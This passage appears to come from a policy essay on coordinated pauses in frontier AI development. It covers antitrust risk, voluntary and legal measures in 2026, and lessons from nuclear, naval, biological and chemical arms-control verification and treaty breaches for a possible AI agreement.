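Amodei thinks competition can also raise standards. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. This is plausible for practices that are easy to adopt and visible to recruits, but harder to believe of a long delay in training. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence in order to lead by example, which encourages others to race.

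### One failed test under four kinds of pause

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett proposed a coordinated pause that would replace these separate promises with a shared trigger. If a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would stop training and deploying it. Other developers would stop work on similar models, restrict access to any they had already released, and hold back related research. Work would resume after someone had analysed the danger and the developers had met a safety threshold.

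Suppose company A's new model can carry out major cyberattacks by itself, while B and C are training similar models.

If pausing is voluntary, company A faces public pressure to publish the result but has no duty to. If A publishes, it and companies B and C each decide whether to stop and when to start again. If A doesn't publish, B and C may learn of the danger only from a whistleblower.

Under a pausing agreement, an outside evaluator runs the test, A has to notify B and C, and all three companies must stop. They watch one another for cheating, take disputes to an arbitrator, and decide together when to resume. A company that wanted to continue badly enough could pay the contractual penalty, and a company that had never signed could ignore the agreement.

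With a common auditor, each company signs a separate contract with the same organisation. The auditor finds the failure, tells A to stop and informs B and C, which must stop too. None may resume until the auditor gives permission. The auditor has access to their models, so it can at least partly check compliance, but it still has no power over a company that refuses to sign.

Under a legal requirement, A must stop work and report the failure to a regulator, which alerts B and C. The auditor investigates under the regulator's supervision. The regulator decides when work may resume and can fine a company that disobeys. Only this version would bind C if C had never agreed to anything.

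Alaga and Schuett thought a common auditor offered the best balance between what would help and what companies might accept. They left open how to decide which models are "similar", so a company could avoid stopping by arguing that its model was different. They also noted that if companies used different auditors, a developer that was behind might exaggerate the danger of its own model to trigger a pause and catch up.

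### What companies have tried

The best-known call for a voluntary pause came before the proposal. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months, but none did. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, says this was because none could be confident that others would follow. Amodei's explanation is instead that the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling dangerous ones. If he is right, better assurances about competitors would not have persuaded Anthropic to stop.

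In August 2026 OpenAI voluntarily paused work on an unreleased model, Astra, stopped about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. It had preliminary evidence that Astra might meet its Critical threshold for cyberattacks, as it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. However, OpenAI was applying its own threshold, and its decision did not oblige any competitor to stop work on a similar model.

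METR's placements give companies a common evaluator, but METR cannot order a pause. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before release. Hassabis had proposed one modelled on the organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Musk wanted American and Chinese developers to test each other's models. This may be harder to win support for, since mutual scrutiny was among the least popular ideas in a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, although more experts favoured it than opposed it.

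Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour without standards, channels for reporting failures and a rule that companies must fix what the tests find.

### Why a joint pause might be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition, but they condemn a few kinds whatever the reasons for them. An agreement to limit output is a standard example. On its face, a joint pause is an agreement among competitors to stop making and releasing products.

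Safety may not be a defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 an association of engineers told the US Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who were not party to any transaction. But even a company that expected to win would have to consider years of litigation and the risk of triple damages.

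He concludes that the legal risk depends on the kind of pause. A voluntary pause raises little concern, because a company that decides alone has made no agreement. A formal agreement to pause carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a common auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still halt another's work. The commitments, notices and penalties that make a pause effective are also good evidence of an unlawful agreement.

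A company can strengthen its own safeguards or delay its own model without agreeing anything with a rival, which supports Altman's statement that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. It could not safely rely on the same reasoning to negotiate a shared stopping date. The legal status of a public offer to stop if others do is less clear, because someone could argue that companies that accepted it had made an agreement, even without signing one.

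Felstead suggests that the federal antitrust agencies publish guidance on safety agreements. The agencies have opened an inquiry into collaboration among competitors. A law requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds would be a cleaner solution, because companies would not be conspiring by obeying it. He opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI companies because they could use it to cover ordinary collusion.

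### What binds the companies now

On 29 September 2026 leading companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose auditors before the standards are ready. None of these deadlines limits the speed of development.

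Three proposals in Congress would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it requires or would require | Reaches a company that declines to join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Mostly voluntary | Whatever the company has promised | No |
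| White House accord | Voluntary | Safety teams and outside auditors | No |
| California's frontier AI law | In force | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Yes, if passed |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Yes, if passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Yes, if passed |

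California's law does not necessarily make the promises described above legally binding. OpenAI complies with the law through a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond those the law requires. Anthropic also uses separate documents to meet legal requirements that differ from its policy. Either company might therefore be able to loosen a voluntary promise without breaking the law.

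Of the three proposals in Congress, only the SAFE AI Act would let the government directly limit the pace of development. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, while Amodei fears that a dangerous swarm of AI agents could appear within six to twelve months. American law would also do little to restrain a Chinese developer training a model in China, and none of the six companies that accepted the accord's deadlines is Chinese.

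## What nuclear arms control shows about false estimates and inspection

A limit that covered both American and Chinese developers would require an agreement between rival governments. The United States and the Soviet Union reached several such agreements on nuclear weapons. Before that, the Americans had twice greatly overestimated what the Soviets were building.

### The bomber gap

In July 1955 the Soviet air force flew ten new long-range bombers over an air show near Moscow. According to the usual account, the same ten circled back out of sight and passed again with eight more, so foreign observers counted 28 without anyone having to state a false number.

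In 1956 American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union could have about 800 heavy bombers by 1960, and Congress voted the Air Force roughly $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested. That July, U-2 spy planes began photographing Soviet bases, and the photographs showed far fewer bombers than the forecast implied. The Soviet Union had fewer than 200 heavy bombers in 1960, while the United States went on to build 744 B-52s.

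### The missile gap

The next false estimate followed real Soviet successes. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. On 5 February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), an official history of the episode, reports that CIA analysts accepted this as fact in June.

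They did have some evidence against a crash programme. A panel of experts had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet missile tests by July 1959, but counted only 15 by late August. The analysts therefore assumed a steadier pace, and their estimate of February 1960 was still far too high:

| Date | Actual Soviet launchers | Main forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140 to 200 | 185 |
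| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250 to 350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350 to 450 | 640 |

Khrushchev's boasts were only part of the reason for the overestimate. The Soviets kept testing their first missile, so analysts reasonably expected them to deploy it widely. But the missile was enormous, needed a great deal of support equipment, and used a fuel that could not stay in it for long, so Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better model.

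The American armed services also had a financial interest in the estimates of Soviet missiles. In August 1960 the Air Force, which would receive much of any new money for missiles, forecast 700 Soviet launchers by mid-1963. The CIA forecast 400. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for funds, forecast 200, which was still more than double the true figure. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* connects the services' positions to their shares of the defence budget.

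By February 1960 nobody had identified an operational Soviet launch site. A working group examined about 95 suspected locations and could confirm only the test range. CIA analysts calculated that a force of the predicted size might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, who should have left plenty of signs. The Air Force replied that the search had missed the sites. Nobody could disprove this, because U-2s had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and their flights over it ended when the Soviets shot one down on 1 May 1960.

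In August the first successful satellite of the Corona programme returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, reported that the missile gap was a hoax. In the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961), analysts cut their figure to between 10 and 25 launchers, although the Air Force still believed there had been about 50 in mid-1961. The analysts also estimated that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, which could not reach the United States but were mostly within range of Europe.

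Meanwhile, the United States had started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. It deployed its first intercontinental missiles in 1959, was ahead of the Soviet Union by 1961 at the latest, and had 1,054 by 1967. Khrushchev's bluff had helped provoke this build-up, which left the Soviet Union further behind.

### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. Each government declared its own moratorium, without a treaty or inspectors.

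The moratorium on nuclear testing weakened in stages. On 29 December 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. France had never joined the moratorium and exploded its first bomb in the Sahara on 13 February 1960. After three more French tests, the Soviet government warned in May 1961 that it might have to resume testing if France continued. On 30 August it announced that it would resume, and it exploded a bomb two days later. The United States resumed testing underground within about two weeks. In October the Soviets set off the largest nuclear explosion in history, equivalent to about 50 million tons of TNT.

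Preparing such a series of nuclear tests takes months, so the Soviets must have begun while they were still observing the moratorium. This is an example of breakout, a secret or sudden advance beyond a limit to gain a lead before others can react. Instruments that detect explosions could not have revealed the preparations.

France gave the Soviets a grievance, but it is hard to know whether the grievance was more than a pretext. Relations were also deteriorating over Berlin, and Soviet weapon designers had new bombs to test. The French example suggests that a single AI developer outside an agreement can give a member an excuse to leave, even if the outsider is well behind the leaders.

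The negotiators had disagreed over inspections, which mattered most for small underground tests that might be mistaken for earthquakes. In 1963 the three governments settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which they could detect from a distance. The ban did not cover underground tests.

### How the two sides learned to check missiles

The first limits on Soviet and American missiles also applied to things each side could observe for itself. The SALT I agreements of 1972 capped launchers for long-range missiles and restricted missile defences. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that the Soviets rejected inspections because they feared espionage, so each side relied on its own satellites and other technology. Missile silos were large and fixed in place, and the two sides agreed not to interfere with each other's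 satellites.

SALT I limited launchers, which the negotiators could count, but it left a large gap by not limiting the number of warheads on each missile. Both countries went on adding warheads, so the number of launchers did not fully reflect how dangerous their weapons were.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Satellites alone could not verify the ban, because many of the missiles travelled on vehicles that could move at night. The two sides therefore exchanged data on the location, number and size of their missiles.

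A state can lie in such a declaration, but a detailed lie is easier to catch. A rival may have to search the whole country to disprove a national total, but can expose a false base-by-base count by visiting a single base. Inspectors mostly counted missiles and measured their length. Teams of 30 lived near a few assembly plants and watched the gates without going inside. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

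Later treaties extended inspections to long-range weapons. New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Its inspectors could count the objects on the front of an opened missile while a soft cover hid their design.

### How the INF Treaty and New START ended

In 2014, 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of secretly developing and testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring had been adequate, though he finds the timing of the accusation hard to interpret. But detecting the missile did not make Russia give it up, and the Americans' main remaining response was to leave the treaty.

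New START outlived the INF Treaty by several years. In 2021 the United States and Russia extended it unconditionally for five years, although some American experts had wanted a shorter extension tied to further talks, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's inspections and data exchange, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War*.

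New START expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with no bilateral limit on their strategic weapons for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia had offered to keep to the old limits for a year if the United States did the same. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), published as those six months ended, reports that Washington instead wanted a better agreement that included China, and that no talks were under way.

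In September the Kremlin said that arms control talks with the United States should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp (2026), *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). The Russian state outlet Sputnik has since reported that Vladimir Putin, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova (2026), *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but agreeing on that need does not itself limit any weapons.

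Russia and the United States had decades of practice at checking each other's missiles, and they still let the last limit lapse. An AI agreement may need good verification methods, but they will not preserve it if the governments stop wanting it.

### Why inspection can be too revealing

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle to limiting weapons is a transparency-security trade-off. Fear of cheating alone does not explain why states rarely agree to limits, they note, because a state could let inspectors in and prove that it was complying. But inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets that help the other side win an arms race or a war.

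In their model, one state may secretly arm and another monitors it. The inspected state complies if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance that inspectors catch a breach in a given period, λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in that period, and k is the cost of secret arming. G is the gain from success compared with being punished, S is what the two states save by avoiding conflict, and δ is the weight they give to the next period.

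Suppose a dispute is worth 10 in total. A war would leave the inspecting state with 7 and the inspected state with 2, and destroy the remaining 1. New weapons would let the inspected state get 9, so G is 7 and S is 1. If δ is 0.9, λ is 10 percent and k is 0.1, inspectors need at least a 54 percent chance of catching a breach.

But the inspecting state must also prefer the agreement to using what it has learned. With these numbers, it would rather attack once inspection had improved its prospects in a war by more than about 0.4. The outcome then depends on how much inspection gives away:

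| Military gain from perfect inspection | Detection needed | Detection the inspected state can safely allow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 82% |
| 1 | 61% | 41% |

In the last row, no level of inspection works. The detection needed rises slightly down the table because a stronger inspecting state will concede less in return for compliance.

In the first row, where inspection reveals nothing of military use, Coe and Vaynman's model always permits a deal, however tempting it is to cheat. If monitoring is perfect, a cheater gets no bigger head start than it would have had without an agreement. This result depends on both sides knowing all the payoffs. If one government doubts that AI is dangerous, for example, the two sides may disagree about what an agreement would save.

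### Evidence from three periods

Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The disputed sites included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of a security service that had hidden the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons.

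Coe and Vaynman believe the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off, but that goes beyond their evidence, since the American government also wanted to remove Saddam from power. The episode still shows that a party can refuse inspection while it is complying, so a refusal is weaker evidence of cheating than it appears.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow their progress. Factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft quickly, so limits on air power would have required inspectors. Britain refused inspection partly because it would have revealed how few supplies the country had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

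Misreporting can make a state less willing to accept inspection. Britain feared that France would stop relying on the British promise of protection. Inspectors would have exposed Khrushchev's bluff by counting his four launchers. An AI developer that had exaggerated its progress to investors would have a similar reason to keep evaluators out, even if it was complying with an agreed limit.

In the Cold War, a proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded eight years later. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites. In the INF talks, the Americans first proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time, then realised they could not accept such visits themselves. The two sides reached agreement after limiting the inspections. At one Soviet plant, for example, a sensor could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted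 one.

These three rivalries account for nearly 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off appeared in all of them, but it did not necessarily cause all of the spending. The trade-off also depends partly on politics. Soviet leaders became more open to inspections in the 1980s after deciding that their military was mainly hiding waste and incompetence. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), Vaynman now argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change can itself make arms control possible.

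Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could inspect a site and report only whether the state was complying. Better sensors could also make some visits unnecessary. A third party helps only if both sides believe it is honest and free of spies, which Iraq had good reason to doubt.

### Baker's lessons for AI, and where missiles differ from software

Baker, who did most of his research as a contractor for OpenAI, concludes that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying limits on AI training that needs thousands of specialised chips would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame. He notes that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failure. However, neither superpower is widely thought to have tried to keep far more strategic weapons than a treaty allowed, so nobody knows whether inspectors would have caught such an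 attempt.

His first lesson is that inspectors can keep accounts of physical objects. This works well for AI chips, which come from only a few factories. But copying a trained model leaves the original in place, so no count changes as it would if someone removed a missile from a declared base. An inventory of chips can limit how much AI a country trains or runs, but it cannot show who has a particular model.

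Better algorithms also weaken a cap on chips. Suppose a treaty allows 100,000 chips, and new methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. After two years, those chips can do what 900,000 could do at the start. SALT I had a similar weakness, since both sides added warheads to their permitted missiles. Inspectors later learned to count the warheads, but they have no way to count algorithmic ideas in a researcher's head. Baker acknowledges that a threshold would have to change as algorithms improved, but the parties might not know about improvements that a rival kept secret.

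His second lesson is about secrecy. The superpowers told each other where their missile bases were, so governments could probably accept disclosing the locations of data centres. They would find it harder to let inspectors learn what the chips were doing. Nuclear inspectors need only count warheads, so a cover can hide the design. With AI, the evidence of a breach may be in the code or training data that the developer most wants to protect. A stolen model can also be used at once, whereas someone who steals a warhead design still has to build the warhead.

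Baker admits that nuclear arms control offers no obvious precedent for inspecting software. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that experts can independently confirm the physical measurements used in nuclear verification but have no comparably accepted way to detect a harmful AI system in advance. Baker proposes building chips that record their activity without exposing secrets, but this depends on technology that still needed development when he wrote.

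Muhammad Amir argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that AI can borrow the structure of nuclear agreements but not their means of enforcement, because nobody can inspect a model as they would a reactor. He is right about models but too pessimistic about computing, which he describes as spread across the global economy. The production of advanced chips is in fact more concentrated than the supply of uranium.

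Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting large AI data centres would cost governments and companies about as much as nuclear inspections do, or less. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, had about $150 million for verification in 2022. The estimate assumes that developers could not get around the rules with ordinary consumer chips. If better algorithms made smaller collections of chips dangerous, inspectors would have many more places to visit.

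Baker also warns against checking only the sites that a state declares, since several countries ran secret nuclear programmes elsewhere. Nuclear inspectors can now wipe surfaces at a suspect site and look for tiny particles of uranium, but a copied model or a new algorithm leaves no similar physical trace. Inspectors of AI development would have to look for data centres instead, and would probably depend on tips from intelligence agencies, as the IAEA does.

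His last lesson is to begin with a modest system and strengthen it when politics allows. The Soviets accepted satellite monitoring in 1972, inspections of intermediate-range missiles in 1987, and inspections of long-range missiles in 1991. This lesson probably applies to AI best because it doesn't require counting anything, but AI will probably develop too fast to leave 15 years between steps. Baker found that nuclear inspectors adopted improvements much faster when a majority vote was enough than when each country had to ratify them. An AI agreement would need that flexibility even more, because a limit based on this year's algorithms could be out of date before every legislature had approved its replacement.

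## What happened when members broke or left arms treaties

The nuclear treaties between the superpowers had so few members that one unwilling government could end them. An AI agreement might have more, and the others would have to decide whether to carry on after one of them cheated or walked out. Members of four other arms control regimes have faced that decision:

| Regime | What it limited | How members checked | Who broke or left it | Time to detection | What the others did |
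|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties, 1922 to 1936 | Size and total tonnage of warships | Each navy's own reports, and spies | Italy and Japan understated ship sizes, and Japan left | Often years | Overlooked most cheating, then raised their own limits |
| Biological Weapons Convention, from 1975 | All germ weapons | No inspections | Soviet Union | Strong suspicion after 4 years, admission after 17 | Accused it but stayed |
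| Chemical Weapons Convention, from 1997 | All chemical weapons | Declarations and inspections | Syria | Doubts within about a year, hidden weapons found after 12 | Suspended its vote |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, from 1970 | Nuclear weapons in all but five member states | Inspections of declared sites | Iraq cheated, and North Korea cheated and left | About 9 years for Iraq, months for North Korea | Strengthened inspections, bargained, imposed sanctions |

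### Warships heavier than their governments reported

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the total tonnage of their battleships in the ratio 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.75 : 1.75. A new battleship could weigh at most 35,000 tons. The tonnage limits allowed the United States and Britain fifteen ships of that size each, Japan nine, and France and Italy five each. The United States, Britain and Japan scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships to comply.

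A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to smaller vessels. According to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*, Britain and the United States could each have 150,000 tons of destroyers and Japan 105,500, while the submarine limit was the same for all three.

Each navy reported the size of its own ships, and no inspectors checked the figures, which would have been hard to verify. Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history, explains that the treaty counted a ship's weight with crew, ammunition and provisions aboard but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. No ship sailed in that condition, so an observer could not get the official figure just from how low a ship sat in the water.

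*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) lists several ships that exceeded treaty weight limits. The Japanese cruiser Atago and the Italian cruiser Gorizia were each 20 percent over their announced size. The British learned about the Gorizia only in 1936, more than four years after it entered service, when an explosion on board forced it into the dockyard at Gibraltar. According to Naval Gazing, Japan's Mogami class was probably an even worse violation. A British naval designer who heard the official figures for these cruisers reportedly said that the Japanese must be either building their ships out of cardboard or lying.

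The United States also exceeded a limit. Its converted aircraft carriers Lexington and Saratoga each weighed about 36,000 tons, although the treaty allowed 33,000 for such conversions. The navy relied on a clause that let members add up to 3,000 tons of protection against bombs and torpedoes to existing ships. It was at least debatable whether that clause covered ships still under construction.

None of this ended the treaties. Downs and colleagues cite Robert Kaufman, who found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations and that domestic politics discouraged it from acting on those it knew about or suspected.

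The treaties ended because Japan left openly. In 1921 its negotiators had asked for 70 percent of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers were reading their telegrams and knew they would settle for 60. Many Japanese officers never accepted the lower ratio. After failing to win equality, Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934 and walked out of the talks on a replacement in January 1936. This is a fairly close precedent for Goldstein and Salib's fear that China would reject a permanent second place in AI, although Japan also wanted a larger fleet because it planned to expand in Asia.

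American and British leaders were confident of winning any race that followed. The U.S. Naval Institute quotes the Washington Post ("no cause for excitement") and the Los Angeles Times ("So now for a naval race!"). It also cites the historian Stephen Pelz, who says the race that led to Pearl Harbor began with this failure.

Britain, France and the United States signed a new naval treaty without Japan in March 1936. Its escalator clauses allowed members to exceed the limits if an outsider did (Naval Gazing, 2019). When Japan would not accept a 14-inch limit on battleship guns, the limit rose to 16 inches. In 1938, after Japan refused to tell the three governments what it was building, they raised the maximum battleship size from 35,000 to 45,000 tons.

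The clauses gave the remaining members an alternative to tolerating Japan's ships or abandoning every limit. But the members had to guess how large a response they needed, and they guessed too low. Japan was building the Yamato, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns. Japan laid it down in November 1937, after its obligations had expired, so Downs and colleagues are mistaken to list it as a violation. The ship's designers had started work while the limits still applied, but no rule prohibited that.

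According to Navy General Board, a naval history site, six countries were designing or building battleships by the mid-1930s, and only Britain, France and the United States felt obliged to respect the treaty limits. Naval Gazing calls it unfair to criticize the treaties for restraining only honest countries, and there is a good argument for its view. The limits probably did little to hold back the American navy, because for years Congress would not pay for all the ships they allowed. Without them, Japan might well have built more than three-fifths of the American tonnage.

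### The Soviet germ weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official documents of the Biological Weapons Convention. At about the time it joined the treaty, it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that developed germ weapons. The whole Soviet germ weapons programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The work did not require large, unusual buildings that a satellite could recognise, and much of the equipment could also be used to make vaccines.

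On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly questioned this in 1980, but the explanation was possible, since people do catch anthrax from infected animals and the disease was known in the region. After Soviet doctors presented their account in America in 1988, some American scientists found it plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons.

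Evidence from inside the country disproved it. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. Two pathologists in Sverdlovsk had secretly kept tissue showing that the victims had breathed in the spores. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson then took a team to the city and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site. Animals had died farther along the same line.

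Some Soviet officials seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating too. President Nixon had renounced germ weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had thought this was a trick. He changed his mind after touring former American weapons sites in December 1991. Alibek had an obvious reason to describe his work as self-defence, and Biopreparat's budget depended on the belief that the Americans were cheating. His account is still plausible, because the treaty gave Soviet officials no way to check whether the Americans were complying.

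American deception may have helped persuade Moscow to break a treaty that the United States was keeping. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reported in 2000 that US intelligence had used double agents to make Moscow think an American programme was continuing in secret. The public evidence for this is thin.

The breach did not lead other members to leave, and the Americans did not resume production. They had given up germ weapons before the treaty existed, mainly because they had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for disease. They therefore lost little by observing the limit alone. In the assurance problem described earlier, a party needs no trust if restraining itself alone is as good for it as an arms race.

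In September 1992 Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to open some sites to visits. The visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. A separate attempt to add inspections to the convention failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. It thought the inspections would miss violations while exposing its defensive research and companies' secrets.

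### Syria's hidden chemical weapons

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare their chemical weapons and the factories that made them, then destroy both while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. Inspectors also routinely visit civilian chemical plants. Any member can request a short-notice "challenge inspection" almost anywhere in another member's territory, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

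The Chemical Weapons Convention worked well for weapons that governments were willing to declare. Russia finished destroying its stockpile in 2017 and the United States in 2023, by which time members had destroyed about 72,000 tonnes in total. The United States was eleven years late, mostly because of technical difficulties and local opposition to burning the chemicals. It reported its delays openly, and nobody seriously thought it was hiding a programme.

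Syria, by contrast, joined after rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013. According to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026), Syria agreed to give up its stockpile under pressure from Russia and the United States, and to avoid American air strikes.

Syria admitted in amendments to its declaration that it had left out parts of its chemical weapons programme. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared and all the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014. Inspectors began to find gaps in the declaration that same year. They eventually raised 26 issues, and by October 2024 Syria had amended its declaration 20 times, according to SNHR, a Syrian human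 rights group.

Inspectors found inconsistencies but could not tell from them where the weapons were. In 2020, after the OPCW concluded that Syria had used chemical weapons in three attacks in March 2017, its members gave Syria 90 days to declare the stocks and facilities involved and settle the remaining issues. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021, seven years after doubts first arose, the members suspended its vote and some other rights. The United States had already bombed Syrian targets in 2017 and, with Britain and France, in 2018. Russia, Syria's ally, used its veto in the Security Council to protect it.

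After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities gave inspectors access to sites and documents. In May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that some were of the type used at Ghouta. Britain's delegate told the Security Council that the find was further proof of deliberate deception. Russia's delegate replied that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself".

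Even with a willing government, the work is slow. The OPCW knows of more than 100 suspected locations beyond the 26 that Syria declared, and by late May it had visited just over 20. Its staff had to leave the country for several weeks in the spring because of threats in the region. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after Syria reported them to the OPCW, and the Syrian army is investigating.

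Members restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, citing changed circumstances, although the OPCW had reported in May that Syria had not completed any of the steps they originally required. Syria began destroying chemical weapon materials around the start of September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapon materials*. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that the OPCW has confirmed that the first 42 bombs were destroyed.

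### Iraq's secret programme and North Korea's exit

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five members to have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their civilian nuclear material.

Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency mainly checked that no declared nuclear material was missing. Iraq passed these checks. The agency's inspectors regularly visited the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, while Iraqi scientists worked on a bomb in other buildings there and at secret sites elsewhere. The Iraqis enriched uranium with giant electromagnets, a method the United States had abandoned after the Second World War because it was inefficient. Much of the science was public, and few people were watching for anyone to try it again.

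The programme had been running for about nine years when Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to admit inspectors with much broader powers. In June 1991 the inspectors tried to enter a military base where Iraq had hidden the equipment. Soldiers fired warning shots, but the inspectors photographed trucks driving away with the magnets.

The other members responded by improving the inspections. In 1992 the agency's board reaffirmed that inspectors could ask to visit places a country had not declared. The Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997, gives inspectors more information and wider access at short notice. It is voluntary, but more than 140 countries have adopted it.

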